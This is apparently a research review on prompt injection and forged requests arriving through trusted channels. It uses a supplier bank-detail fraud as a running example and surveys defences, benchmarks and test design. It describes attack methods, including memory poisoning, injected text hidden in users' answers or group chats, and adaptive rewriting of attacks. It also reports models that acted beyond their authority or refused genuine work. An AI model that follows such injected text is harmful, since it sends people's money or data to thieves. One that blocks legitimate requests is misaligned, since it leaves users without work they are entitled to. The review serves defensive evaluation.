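For the supplier's payment, the most important limit is that Dongol's work covers leaks but excludes injections that make an assistant act without revealing anything, such as sending the company's money to a thief's account. Costa and colleagues' first rule covers this case because the code refuses any payment whose account number has an untrusted label. But the rule won't stop the payment if the company has labelled the thief's email as trusted.

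## How should an assistant weigh a request that is probably genuine?

Nearly every message from a familiar account is genuine. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent in 2018 and found 1,902 phishing emails sent by attackers from hijacked employee accounts, or about one in 59,000. The true number was probably higher, because the study could count only attacks that somebody reported or its detector caught. Even so, an assistant that distrusted every email from a colleague would wrongly distrust tens of thousands of genuine emails for each phishing email it caught.

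An assistant that trusted every request that seemed genuine would nearly always be right, but one mistake could cost a company more than years of routine requests had saved it.

### What it costs to ignore requests

In most prompt injection tests, a model passes if it doesn't follow the injected instruction. It may have recognised the instruction as part of the text and handled it as information, or skipped it altogether. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that distinguishes these two outcomes. Each of its 1,168 examples has a question inserted into a text that the model must translate, edit or search for names. In one example, the model has to list the universities in a text, and the inserted question asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has followed the inserted text. One that adds Stanford to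 the list has correctly treated the question as part of the text, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it.

Security here is the share of examples in which the model doesn't answer the question, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't ignore the question. None of the 48 configurations did well on both.

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.6% | 89.9% |
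| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |

More reasoning made models more secure, by an average of 12.6 percentage points at the high setting, and barely changed their fidelity. In another 252 tasks with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but their fidelity was only 53.2–72.6%.

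Suppose the user asks for a summary of the supplier thread, and the assistant skips anything that sounds like an order. The summary might leave out both the new bank account and the question about the delivery date. The user would then lose the chance to notice a fraud and would also miss a genuine request.

Training can recover much of this loss. Hermon and colleagues trained a small model with Meta SecAlign to prefer handling the inserted text as data, then ignoring it, with obeying it as the last choice. On editing tasks, which were not in the training data, the share of inserted text it ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still obeyed less than 1%. They used fixed attacks, so it isn't clear how well the training would work against an attacker who adapts.

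Acting on requests is harder than keeping them in a summary. Every task in Li and colleagues' AgentDyn benchmark depends on a helpful instruction from a third party. Several defences left the assistant almost unable to work. The table shows results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
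| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT, which checks changes to an initial plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard, which filters suspicious text | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI, another filter | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues told the assistants to finish every task without asking the user to confirm anything, because they otherwise often stopped to ask. The results therefore show how much utility is lost when requests are blocked and nobody can make exceptions. GPT-4o is also an old model, but *MetaPI* (2026), which tested eight defences against adaptive attacks in other realistic settings, likewise found none that combined high utility with strong security.

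### Contextual integrity

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for assistants that deal with other people. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results can properly go to a doctor but not to an employer.

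The theory describes each flow by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the condition that permits it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five parameters to an assistant's actions. In the supplier case, the sender is whoever wrote the message, the receiver is the owner of the new account, and the party concerned is the company whose money it is. The action is a change of payment details, and the condition is that the user has authorised it. A fraudulent message gives a false value for at least one parameter, and the action would be appropriate if that value were true.

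In one example, an email asks for an employee's travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The assistant needs to know whether that is true. If a defence stops the email from having any influence, the employee won't get the refund even when the approval is real.

One test of this argument used 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. Two filters for catching prompt injections barely distinguished the versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The filters were given only the email, and nothing in an email shows what the user has authorised.

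The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary, so it should not have replied to anyone. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those claiming authority. Meta SecAlign, the same model with extra training against injections, replied to 85.1% and 88.2%. In a separate test with more obvious attacks, neither model sent anything, but Meta SecAlign warned the user about only 54.6% of the attacks, while Llama warned about 89.8%. This is good evidence that a model can resist familiar injections without recognizing what its user has permitted, although it comes from only one pair of models.

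Models can also treat permission for one request as permission for another. In 100 test threads, a colleague's email contained an internal request that the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Once the user said that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

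Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that some mistakes are unavoidable. If the assistant can't tell whether the user has approved a new account or a thief has invented the approval, it must pay with the same probability, $q$, in both cases. It therefore pays the thief with probability $q$ and holds up the genuine supplier with probability $1-q$. These probabilities add up to 1, so making one mistake less likely makes the other more likely.

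The "always" in the paper's title is stronger than the proof supports. The proof doesn't show that a company will face two such situations, and a phone call to the supplier would usually distinguish them. The proof applies to claims that nobody can check, or that nobody has checked by the time the assistant must decide.

### The case for strict separation

Researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions argue for enforced limits in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). They want security to hold even if the model behaves badly, so they object to any design in which the model's reading of the context is the last safeguard. A model's decisions can vary from one run to the next, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until it works.

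Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own results support this objection. When the user asked only for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied to 0.67% of their original emails. A second copy of the same model then acted as the attacker and repeatedly revised the emails in response to the assistant's reactions, after which the attack succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

A rule enforced outside the model gives the same answer each time, and people can inspect it. If they make it stricter, everything it used to block stays blocked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that strict separation may be too restrictive for many tasks, because assistants often have to learn what to do from what they read. It proposes "endorsement", a controlled exception that treats a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. A digital signature could help justify an exception, but it shows only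 where a message came from, not whether the content is safe or correct.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also want software to verify claims while the model reasons about the context. The harder problem is who writes the exceptions, because someone has to turn a request like "deal with the supplier thread" into a precise policy, and no reliable method exists for that. A company can still write fixed rules for the few actions where one mistake is very expensive, such as changing where payments go, and leave delivery dates and order templates to the model's judgement.

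### Evidence about a particular request

An assistant should give more weight to who could have written a message than to the name on it. In Seip and colleagues' test of ten difficult tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to an impersonator whose address resembled a coworker's, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Checking the address against the company's contact list would catch a lookalike address, but not an intruder using the real account.

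An assistant can easily set aside a request that has nothing to do with the user's task. But a request's fit with the task is weaker evidence that it is genuine than it might seem, because an attacker who has read the thread will ask for something that fits.

Seeing a person's earlier requests helps the assistant recognise an unusual one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 300 scenarios in which the user let the assistant handle certain requests from another person, who later asked for something outside that scope. With no earlier requests to compare, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the out-of-scope request 29.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After one to ten ordinary requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still carried out requests that the user had authorised just as often.

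Wei and colleagues found the opposite when they tested trusted channels. Longer conversations made attacks more successful, probably because the attackers disguised harmful requests as normal work. A long history makes an abnormal request stand out, but it also gives the assistant more reasons to accept one that looks normal.

Timing is weak evidence of whether a request is genuine. Ho and colleagues found that attackers sent 98% of their phishing campaigns on weekdays, and more than 80% during the account owner's usual working hours. A request to pay into a new bank account is a much clearer departure from past requests, although genuine suppliers do sometimes change banks.

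The stakes also matter, even when the evidence stays the same. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that saved a delivery address 60 days ago. It can send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. Reversibility matters too. A user can move a meeting back to its old time, but a company may never recover money sent to a thief.

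Finally, there may be a way to check the request independently, such as phoning a number the company recorded years ago. A number given in the suspicious email is useless for this, because whoever wrote the email chose it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are for illustration only. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is forged, $d$ the share of forgeries that a check would catch, $L$ the loss from acting on a forgery, and $c$ the cost of the check. On average, the check prevents a loss of $p \times d \times L$, so it is worth making if

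$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose a fraudulent change of bank details would cost the company 20,000 euros, and a phone call to the supplier costs 15 euros in staff time and catches every forgery. The call is worthwhile if $p$, the probability that the request is forged, is above 15/20,000, or 0.075%. For a request to move a meeting, a mistake might waste 30 euros' worth of time, and an equally reliable check might cost 2 euros, so the threshold is 2/30, or about 6.7%. An assistant that is 99% sure each request is genuine should check the bank details but move the meeting without checking.

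The assistant doesn't need a precise estimate of $p$ for the bank details, because the company should make the phone call whether the chance of forgery is 0.1% or 30%.

The assistant does need to estimate $p$ for the kind of request it has received. Ho and colleagues' figure of one in 59,000 is far below the threshold, but it covers emails of every kind. Suppose one forged email in 50 asks for a change of bank details, compared with one genuine email in 20,000. About 0.7% of such requests would then be forged, which is nine times the threshold.

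The value of $d$ depends on how the assistant checks. If it replies in the supplier thread to ask whether the new account is genuine, an intruder in the contact's account can say yes. Ho and colleagues describe a real attacker who answered recipients when they asked whether an email was authentic. This check therefore has a $d$ near zero and is almost worthless however high $p$ is, and a reassuring answer could make the assistant more confident in the fraud.

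Even if checking a payment request would be worthless, that is not a reason to pay. The formula compares acting at once with checking first, and leaves out the option of not acting. Wang and colleagues include all three options and show that, under certain conditions, the best choice changes from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check, as the possible loss grows.

Suppose 1% of requests are forged, and a 15-euro check correctly identifies 95% of genuine requests and 95% of forged ones. If the assistant declines a request, someone else has to sort it out, which costs 50 euros. The check rejects 5.9% of requests, most of them genuine, and misses one forgery in 20.

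| Response | Expected cost in euros |
|---|---|
| Act at once | $0.01L$ |
| Check, then act only if the request passes | $15 + 0.059 \times 50 + 0.0005L$ |
| Decline | $50$ |

Acting at once is cheapest if the possible loss is below about 1,900 euros. Checking first is cheapest from there up to about 64,000 euros. Above that, declining is cheapest because a forgery might pass the check. A perfect check would remove the upper limit on checking.

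Wang and colleagues built a system on this principle and tested it on out-of-date memories, not forgeries. It spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, with almost the same rate of harm (7.0%, compared with 6.8% for the fixed policy).

Other researchers have derived similar thresholds. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), which is about voice assistants, adapts an old rule for when a classifier should abstain, so that an assistant needs more confidence to act without asking when a mistake would cost more. Hermon and colleagues consider whether to drop a suspicious passage from a text. If wrongly dropping it costs $C_{\text{fid}}$ and wrongly keeping it costs $C_{\text{sec}}$, the system should drop the passage when the chance that it is hostile exceeds

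$$\frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}$$

A translation program should therefore keep nearly every passage, whereas an assistant that can make payments should drop passages even on weak evidence that they are hostile. A more capable model may be better at estimating how likely a passage is to be hostile, but it can't work out how much harm each kind of mistake would do unless someone tells it about the business.

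All of these formulas treat the chance of forgery as fixed, but thieves could learn that a company never checks requests below a certain amount and ask for slightly less. Checking a few small requests at random would make this riskier.

### When a question creates a new opening

Asking the user is often the easiest check, but the answer also arrives through a channel that other people may be able to influence. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 728 task-attack combinations based on AgentDojo. In one version, the user gave complete instructions and the attacker's text arrived in ordinary tool output. In the other, the user left out a necessary detail, such as a date or recipient, so the assistant had to ask for it, and the attacker's text arrived with the answer.

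| Model | Complete instructions, attack in tool output | Assistant asks, attack in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both versions. The models that fell for the attack often completed the user's task as well, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

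The two columns differ both in whether the assistant asked a question and in where the attack arrived. Sehwag and colleagues also tested the effect of asking alone, by placing the attack in ordinary tool output whether or not the assistant had asked a question. Attacks on the Gemini models succeeded 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points more often after a question. The success rate hardly changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it fell for DeepSeek V3.2 and the Qwen3 models. Most of the danger therefore seems to come from trusting everything in the answer.

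An assistant should normally trust its user's answer, but the answer may contain someone else's words. Sehwag and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- The user looks up the answer in a document or email that an attacker has altered, and passes on what it says.
- The assistant asks in a shared Slack or Teams channel where other people can reply, or by email, where someone can forge a reply.
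- Software between the user and the assistant assembles the answer and includes text from outside.

In the supplier case, there is a serious risk that if the assistant asks which account to pay, the user may open the thread and copy out the thief's number. It would be better to ask whether anyone has phoned the supplier on the number in the company's records, because the user can't answer that from the thread. The assistant should also use the answer only for what it asked. If it asked for a date and the reply also contains a new instruction, it has learned the date but still needs to consider where the instruction came from.

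Filtering suspicious text reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Flash from 35.7% to 27.0%, and restricting tools reduced it to 23.9%. The tests covered only one missing detail and one question at a time. Sehwag and colleagues expect longer exchanges to give attackers more opportunities.

### Choosing a response

An assistant has more options than obeying a message or ignoring it.

| Response | When it fits | Example from the supplier thread |
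|---|---|---|
| Act | The user's request covers it, and a mistake would be cheap or easy to undo | Confirm the delivery date |
| Act in part | One message mixes a routine request with a risky one | Confirm the date, but leave the bank details alone |
| Report | The user asked only for information, or would want to know about the request | Say that a message asks for payment to a new account |
| Check by another route | A mistake would be expensive, and a good independent check exists | Have someone phone the supplier on the number in the company's records |
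| Decline | No available check is good enough, or the request falls outside anything the user wanted | Refuse to send a list of the company's other suppliers |

To act on only some of the requests in a thread, an assistant must judge each one separately, which GPT-5.2 often failed to do in the threads that mixed two requests. A user can make these judgments easier by saying in advance which actions need approval.

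An assistant reporting a request should make clear where the information came from. If it writes "The supplier has changed banks," it presents an unverified claim as fact, and a busy employee might act on it. It could instead write, "We received a request from the supplier's address to use a new account, and nobody has confirmed it."

Declining a genuine request leaves the user without help, even when declining is the right choice. On two sets of ordinary tasks with no attacks, Seip and colleagues' system completed 30.6% and 50.5%, while an unprotected assistant running the same model completed 58.3% and 90.9%. Some of the tasks depended on information that nobody could check independently. They give the example of a user who wants to buy a laptop that meets a certain condition, when the only evidence is the seller's own description. An assistant can partly make up for declining by telling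 the user what it has left undone and what would let it continue.

If the supplier's invoice is due and nobody is available to make the call, the assistant should leave the payment unsent and tell the user why. A late payment might mean a fee and an apology, which would hurt the company far less than losing 20,000 euros.

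## How should tests of this behaviour be built?

An assistant that handles the supplier thread well confirms the delivery date, holds the payment and tells the user why. It would pass most published tests simply because the thief didn't get paid, but so would an assistant that skipped the whole thread or stopped working halfway.

To tell these assistants apart, a tester has to specify more than the hostile message. Chang and colleagues treat the injected instruction, the user's task and the system's circumstances, such as its trusted sources, memory and tools, as one case. If any of the three parts is missing, there may be no right answer to score against.

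### Nine dimensions

Chang and colleagues classify injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. The last column of the table applies these dimensions to an invented case in which the user has asked the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice, and a thief has written to the thread with a new account number.

| Dimension | Categories | The thief's message |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted under the system's policy | Depends on whether the company trusts the contact's address |
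| Fragmentation | One piece of text, or several that work together | One piece |
| Visibility | The user can see it, or it is hidden | Visible |
| Interpretability | Readable as it stands, or in need of translation or decoding | Readable |
| Conditionality | Always applies, or applies only if a stated condition holds | Always applies |
| Change to stored state | None, or a lasting change to memory, preferences, skills or settings | None, unless it asks the assistant to save the number |
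| Topic | Unrelated or related to the user's task | Related |
| Intended effect | Different actions, or the same actions with different content | The same payment, to a different account |
| User's task | The attacker wants to disrupt it or to preserve it | Disrupt it, because the supplier doesn't get paid |

They included a dimension only if its two categories differ in which defences can work or what a defence has to observe. For example, a check on the names and order of the assistant's actions might catch a payment that nobody asked for, but not a changed account number.

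The source label is especially important for trusted channels. Each company sets its own policy on which sources to trust, so a defence that restricts untrusted text might apply to a colleague's email at one company but not at another. A tester studying how an assistant treats trusted senders therefore has to run the case with the sender on the trusted list.

Memory poisoning changes stored state, so a test that ends with the session can't show whether the assistant would later retrieve a stranger's instruction and treat it as trusted guidance.

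### Gaps in the existing benchmarks

Nine dimensions with two categories each give 512 complete combinations, too many to cover. Chang and colleagues instead looked at the 36 pairs of dimensions, which have four combinations each, or 144 in total. They found that 19 of these were missing from all nine benchmarks they examined. Fifteen of those 19 were among the 36 combinations that pair two less common properties, such as an attack being split into several pieces.

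Neither AgentDojo nor IPIArena (the published attacks from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described) specifies whether the system trusts the source of the injected text. Much of the evidence about defences, including the main results for FIDES and CaMeL, comes from AgentDojo. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence about what an assistant would do with a message from a sender the company has chosen to trust.

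Chang and colleagues also tested whether filling a gap would change the results. They paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting with a randomly chosen attack. GPT-5.6 Terra then rewrote each case so that the attack depended on a condition, concerned the same subject as the user's task, and changed the content of an action without adding a new action.

The assistant, which ran GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted all 40 original attacks and completed every user task. On the 40 rewritten cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no added defence and 20% of the time with MELON, which compares the assistant's behaviour with and without the user's task. The table shows three defences that did better.

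| Defence | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor, in which a model removes suspected injections | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa, a small model that detects injections | 7.5% | 40% |

Each case ran once, so these attack success rates represent one successful attack against CaMeL, three against each of the other two defences, and seven with no defence. The security ranking could easily change in another run. CaMeL completed 11 tasks and PromptArmor completed 36, a difference in usefulness that is much harder to attribute to chance.

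The rewriting sometimes changed the user's task as well as the attack, so the experiment doesn't show which property made the attacks succeed. It also kept source trust and stored state fixed, so the two dimensions that matter most for trusted channels are still untested in this way.

The perfect score on the original cases is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose each attack independently succeeds with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no successes in 40 trials is $(1-p)^{40}$, and the highest rate that a 95% confidence bound leaves open is the one that makes this chance 5%:

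$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072$$

Zero successes in 40 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.2%. To rule out a rate above 1%, a tester would need 299 trials without a success. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they would need about 3,000.

Even this bound applies only to cases like the ones tested. The rate on the rewritten cases was more than twice 7.2%. Cases that share one simulated inbox and a handful of attacker goals also aren't fully independent, so 40 of them provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

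### What four benchmarks measure

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office, Slack, a bank and a travel agency. Pairing each task with each attacker goal for its setting gives 629 attack cases. Ordinary code checks the result, for instance by looking at the bank's records, because an injection that fools the assistant might also fool a language model used as the judge.

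Some tests measure how many tasks the assistant completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack ("utility under attack"), and how often the attacker succeeds. These tests count a task under attack as complete only if the attack had no side effects. Chang and colleagues scored the task and the attack separately, so "utility under attack" can mean different things in different papers.

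Some of AgentDojo's checks were faulty. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that in one task the injected text replaced the items and amounts in a bill the assistant was supposed to pay, so no assistant could have completed the task, however well it resisted the attack. In another, the assistant had to send someone a summary, and failed unless that person's inbox gained exactly one message. After they corrected such cases, GPT-4o's measured utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

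They found a worse fault in another test, Agent Security Bench, which added the attacker's tools to the assistant's selection even when the assistant hadn't chosen them. When they stopped this, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

AgentDojo is designed to let people add new attacks, but many studies use the standard ones. Its injected instructions all come from the attacker, so the benchmark can't measure how often an assistant refuses similar but genuine requests.

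*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected much more varied attacks through a public competition against a simulated email assistant. The 839 participants knew which defences they faced and could keep revising their emails. They made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 distinct texts. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past any detector, and make the assistant send a message with the right recipient and content.

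The organisers recorded each of these steps. In the first phase, about 362,000 of 371,000 emails reached the model. Detectors missed about 180,000 of them, of which 7,200 made the assistant call the email tool and 3,000 made it do so with every detail right. Detectors caught another 21,400 emails that also made the assistant get every detail right. The detectors therefore stopped nearly nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This can't be seen from the overall success rate, which was under 1%.

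The collected attacks also worked against later models. The same attacks, unchanged, succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign and 22.8% of the time against GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with at most 0.2% for GPT-5 in other tests of agents. Many read like ordinary work email, and detectors that looked only at the text caught just 60–68% of the first phase's working attacks.

People used different methods of attack, but nearly everyone had the same goal of making the assistant send one email. The user had only asked for a summary or an answer to a question, so sending the email was always wrong. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked how often the detectors flagged harmless email, but not whether the assistant could still carry out a request that its user wanted.

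Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested OpenClaw on a real machine, with test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They ran 169 attacks through seven channels. For attacks with a concrete effect, such as a transfer, they checked whether it had happened. The overall success rate ranged from 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

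All 15 attacks through group chats worked against all five models. This was probably because OpenClaw's software gave group messages the user role, even when they came from strangers who couldn't have messaged the assistant privately.

These 15 cases account for most of Opus 4.6's 18 failures. Outside group chats, it failed only three times in 154 cases, or 1.9%. Its overall failure rate would have been much higher if the benchmark had included more group chat cases. A single overall rate is therefore of little use to a company unless its assistant reads the same mix of channels as the benchmark.

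Zhao and colleagues ran each case once and gave no margins of error. They measured usefulness on a separate set of ordinary tasks, where their defence interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls. Most of those calls probably didn't resemble the attacks, so the result provides little evidence of how often the defence would interrupt a genuine payment.

The attacks in LivePI differ between channels, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the channel from that of the wording. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tests the same text in a tool's output and in the description of the tool given to the model. In 35 of 78 pairs of models, the model that was safer in one place was less safe in the other. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time in outputs and 74.6% in descriptions, while the rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% in outputs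 and 6.8% in descriptions.

Most models changed much less than Gemini 3 Flash. For the median model, testing only outputs understated the worse of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points. But nobody could have known beforehand that Gemini 3 Flash would be an exception, so testers should place the same request in every channel their assistant reads.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line assistants, combining 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios. Nearly all the models were tested both with and without attacks. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a model acting as judge, and 15.4% according to checks in ordinary code. GPT-5 followed the attacker in 26.3% of attacked runs, according to the judge, but completed the user's task in 94.3% of them, so users would often have noticed nothing wrong.

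Results also depended on the program around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in a simple research agent and repeated them on the same models in Claude Code or Codex, where only 102 worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second run in the original program too, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between programs. The result is still a good reason to test the finished assistant and not just its model.

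INFUSE covers only technical work, and all its injected instructions are hostile. None of the four benchmarks scores how an assistant treats something it saved in an earlier session.

### A written trust policy

A test of trusted channels needs a policy that states what each person who can write to a channel may tell the assistant, ask it to do, and approve. The tester should write the policy before running the test, because otherwise people could argue about the right answer after seeing the result.

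*MetaPI* has a useful rule for deciding what counts as an attack. It distinguishes bystanders, whose text the assistant merely comes across, from participants, whose information the task needs. Any harmful outcome caused by a bystander's text counts as an attack. A participant's text counts as one only if the participant uses it to claim or decide something beyond their authority. For example, a company may change the amount on a bill it sends, and a job applicant may describe their own qualifications but can't declare that the human resources department has approved them.

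Applied strictly, this rule would leave out much of the supplier problem. The supplier is a participant and is entitled to say where to send its money, so if a thief using the contact's account sends a different bank account number, the rule would probably classify it as ordinary false data. A test of trusted channels should include this case whether or not it counts as prompt injection.

A policy for the supplier thread could have four parts:

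- The user may order payments to any account in the company's supplier record.
- The supplier's contact may ask about deliveries, and the assistant may answer from the order records.
- The contact may propose a new account, but only the accounts department can enter it in the supplier record, after phoning the number already on file.
- Until that entry exists, the assistant must hold the payment and tell the user why. A claim in the thread that somebody has approved the change doesn't count.

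The policy does not mention whether a message sounds suspicious, so a tester can apply it to both a well-written fraud and a clumsy but genuine request.

### Matched pairs

*When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) recommends testing assistants on authorised and unauthorised tasks that differ only in a detail such as the recipient or the requester's authority. An assistant that refuses anything resembling an attack would then fail the authorised tasks.

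*IBBench-Light* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why testers should score paired tests together. In each pair, models received the same record, containing a reference code and a short instruction. In one version the user wanted the instruction carried out, and in the other the user wanted only the code. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 132 of 144 records in the first version and 109 in the second, but it succeeded in both versions on only 97.

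If a model gets a share $A$ of one version right and a share $B$ of the other, the share of pairs it gets completely right must satisfy

$$\max(0,\, A+B-1) \;\le\; \text{pairs right} \;\le\; \min(A, B)$$

Qwen3-4B got both versions right for 97 records, the lowest number possible given its separate scores (132 + 109 − 144 = 97), because it never failed both versions of the same record. It could have had the same two scores with 109 pairs right.

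The models in this study were small, the instructions were harmless, and the scoring was strict about format. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the setting that determines where Phi-4-mini stops writing, its score went from 0 to 62 pairs. Testers should therefore check that failures come from bad judgement, not from an extra sentence at the end of an answer.

A matched pair for the supplier thread could look like this:

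| | Genuine version | Forged version |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Pay the latest invoice and deal with the rest of the thread | The same |
| Newest messages | One asks for a delivery date; one gives a new account and says that accounts has confirmed it | The same |
| Sender field | The contact's usual address | The same |
| Real writer, known only to the tester | The contact | A thief using the contact's account |
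| Supplier record | New account, with a note of the confirming phone call | Old account, with no note |
| Correct result | Confirm the delivery date and pay the new account | Confirm the delivery date, hold the payment, and report that the record doesn't support the request |
| Wrongly refused request | Holding the payment | Not confirming the delivery date |
| Attack success | Not applicable | Paying the new account |

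The supplier record has to differ between the versions, or the test would reward guessing. A tester can include pairs with identical records, but then the right answer in both versions is to hold the payment and ask.

The assistant might also learn to pay whenever it finds a note about a phone call, so some extra cases should contain a note about another supplier or one that confirms a different account number. Others could move the request to a shared document or a group chat.

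Models don't always give the same answer twice, so each version needs several runs. *DIBench* (2026), a test for assistants that operate phones, sets a reasonable example. It repeats each task ten times by default, using the same random seeds for the clean and attacked versions.

### Separate scores

The table shows invented results for three assistants on 100 pairs like the one above. It counts only what they did about the payment.

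| Assistant | Forged requests paid | Genuine requests wrongly held | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays whatever the thread asks | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Never pays a new account | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Checks the supplier record | 4% | 6% | 90–94% |

A test that reported only attack success would rank the second assistant first. Reporting only overall accuracy on realistic mail could be worse. If 0.7% of requests to change bank details are forged, the assistant that pays everything is right 99.3% of the time, while the one that checks the record is right about 94% of the time.

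The separate rates let a company estimate the results for its own mail. Out of 10,000 such requests, 70 would be forged and 9,930 genuine. The assistant that checks the record would pay about three thieves and wrongly hold about 600 genuine payments. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a theft and a delay cost. The tester should also report how much of the user's other work the assistant completed, such as confirming the delivery date.

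*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that attack success rates don't measure how serious each success was. Reading a file without permission and sending money that nobody can recover each count as one success. The paper says these rates also fail to capture wrongly refused tasks.

An assistant can also pass a test for different reasons. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes an assistant that recognises an injected instruction and declines it from one that continues its task without ever taking up the instruction. Continuing is easier when the instruction is unrelated to the task. In the supplier thread the request fits the task, so an assistant that passed other tests by simply continuing might fail this one.

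Checks in ordinary code are best for payments, because the bank's records show whether a payment was made. Code can't easily be used to check whether the assistant gave the user a fair account of an unconfirmed request. A person or a model has to read the answer, and testers often use a model. Nguyen and colleagues measured how closely model judges agreed with people, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single judge scored 0.53 and tended to miss successful attacks, while a panel of three models from different companies scored 0.92.

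### Memory across sessions

To test memory, the tester needs at least two sessions and a record of each stage. In the first session, the assistant reads the forged message while doing something else, such as summarising the week's mail. The tester compares the assistant's saved notes from before and after this session. Some ordinary sessions follow. The user then asks the assistant to pay the supplier, and the tester records whether it retrieves the new account number and whether it pays.

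The stages need separate scores because, in MPBench, the same model saved and followed hostile text at very different rates in two programs, OpenClaw and Hermes.

Later stages can have too little data. If the assistant saves the false number in only three of 40 runs and pays in none of those three, the same calculation as before gives an upper limit of 63% on the true payment rate. The tester can avoid this by planting the note directly in a separate set of runs, as Pulipaka and colleagues did.

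Memory tests also need genuine requests. The supplier's contact might write that deliveries will arrive before noon from now on, and the assistant should still remember this a month later. Without such cases, an assistant that saves nothing would get the best score. The tester should also check whether the false note is still in memory when the test ends, because it could lead to a payment next month even if it didn't this month.

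### Attackers who adapt

Testing only with fixed attacks can make a defence look much more effective than it is. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested two defences in AgentDojo's Slack setting in three stages, moving to the next stage only when an attack failed. They began with AgentDojo's own attacks, then used more deceptive templates, and finally had a model revise the attack up to ten times using information about the defence.

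| Defence | After AgentDojo's attacks | After deceptive templates | After adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer, in which a model rewrites each tool's output | 0.0% | 12.5% | 30.0% |

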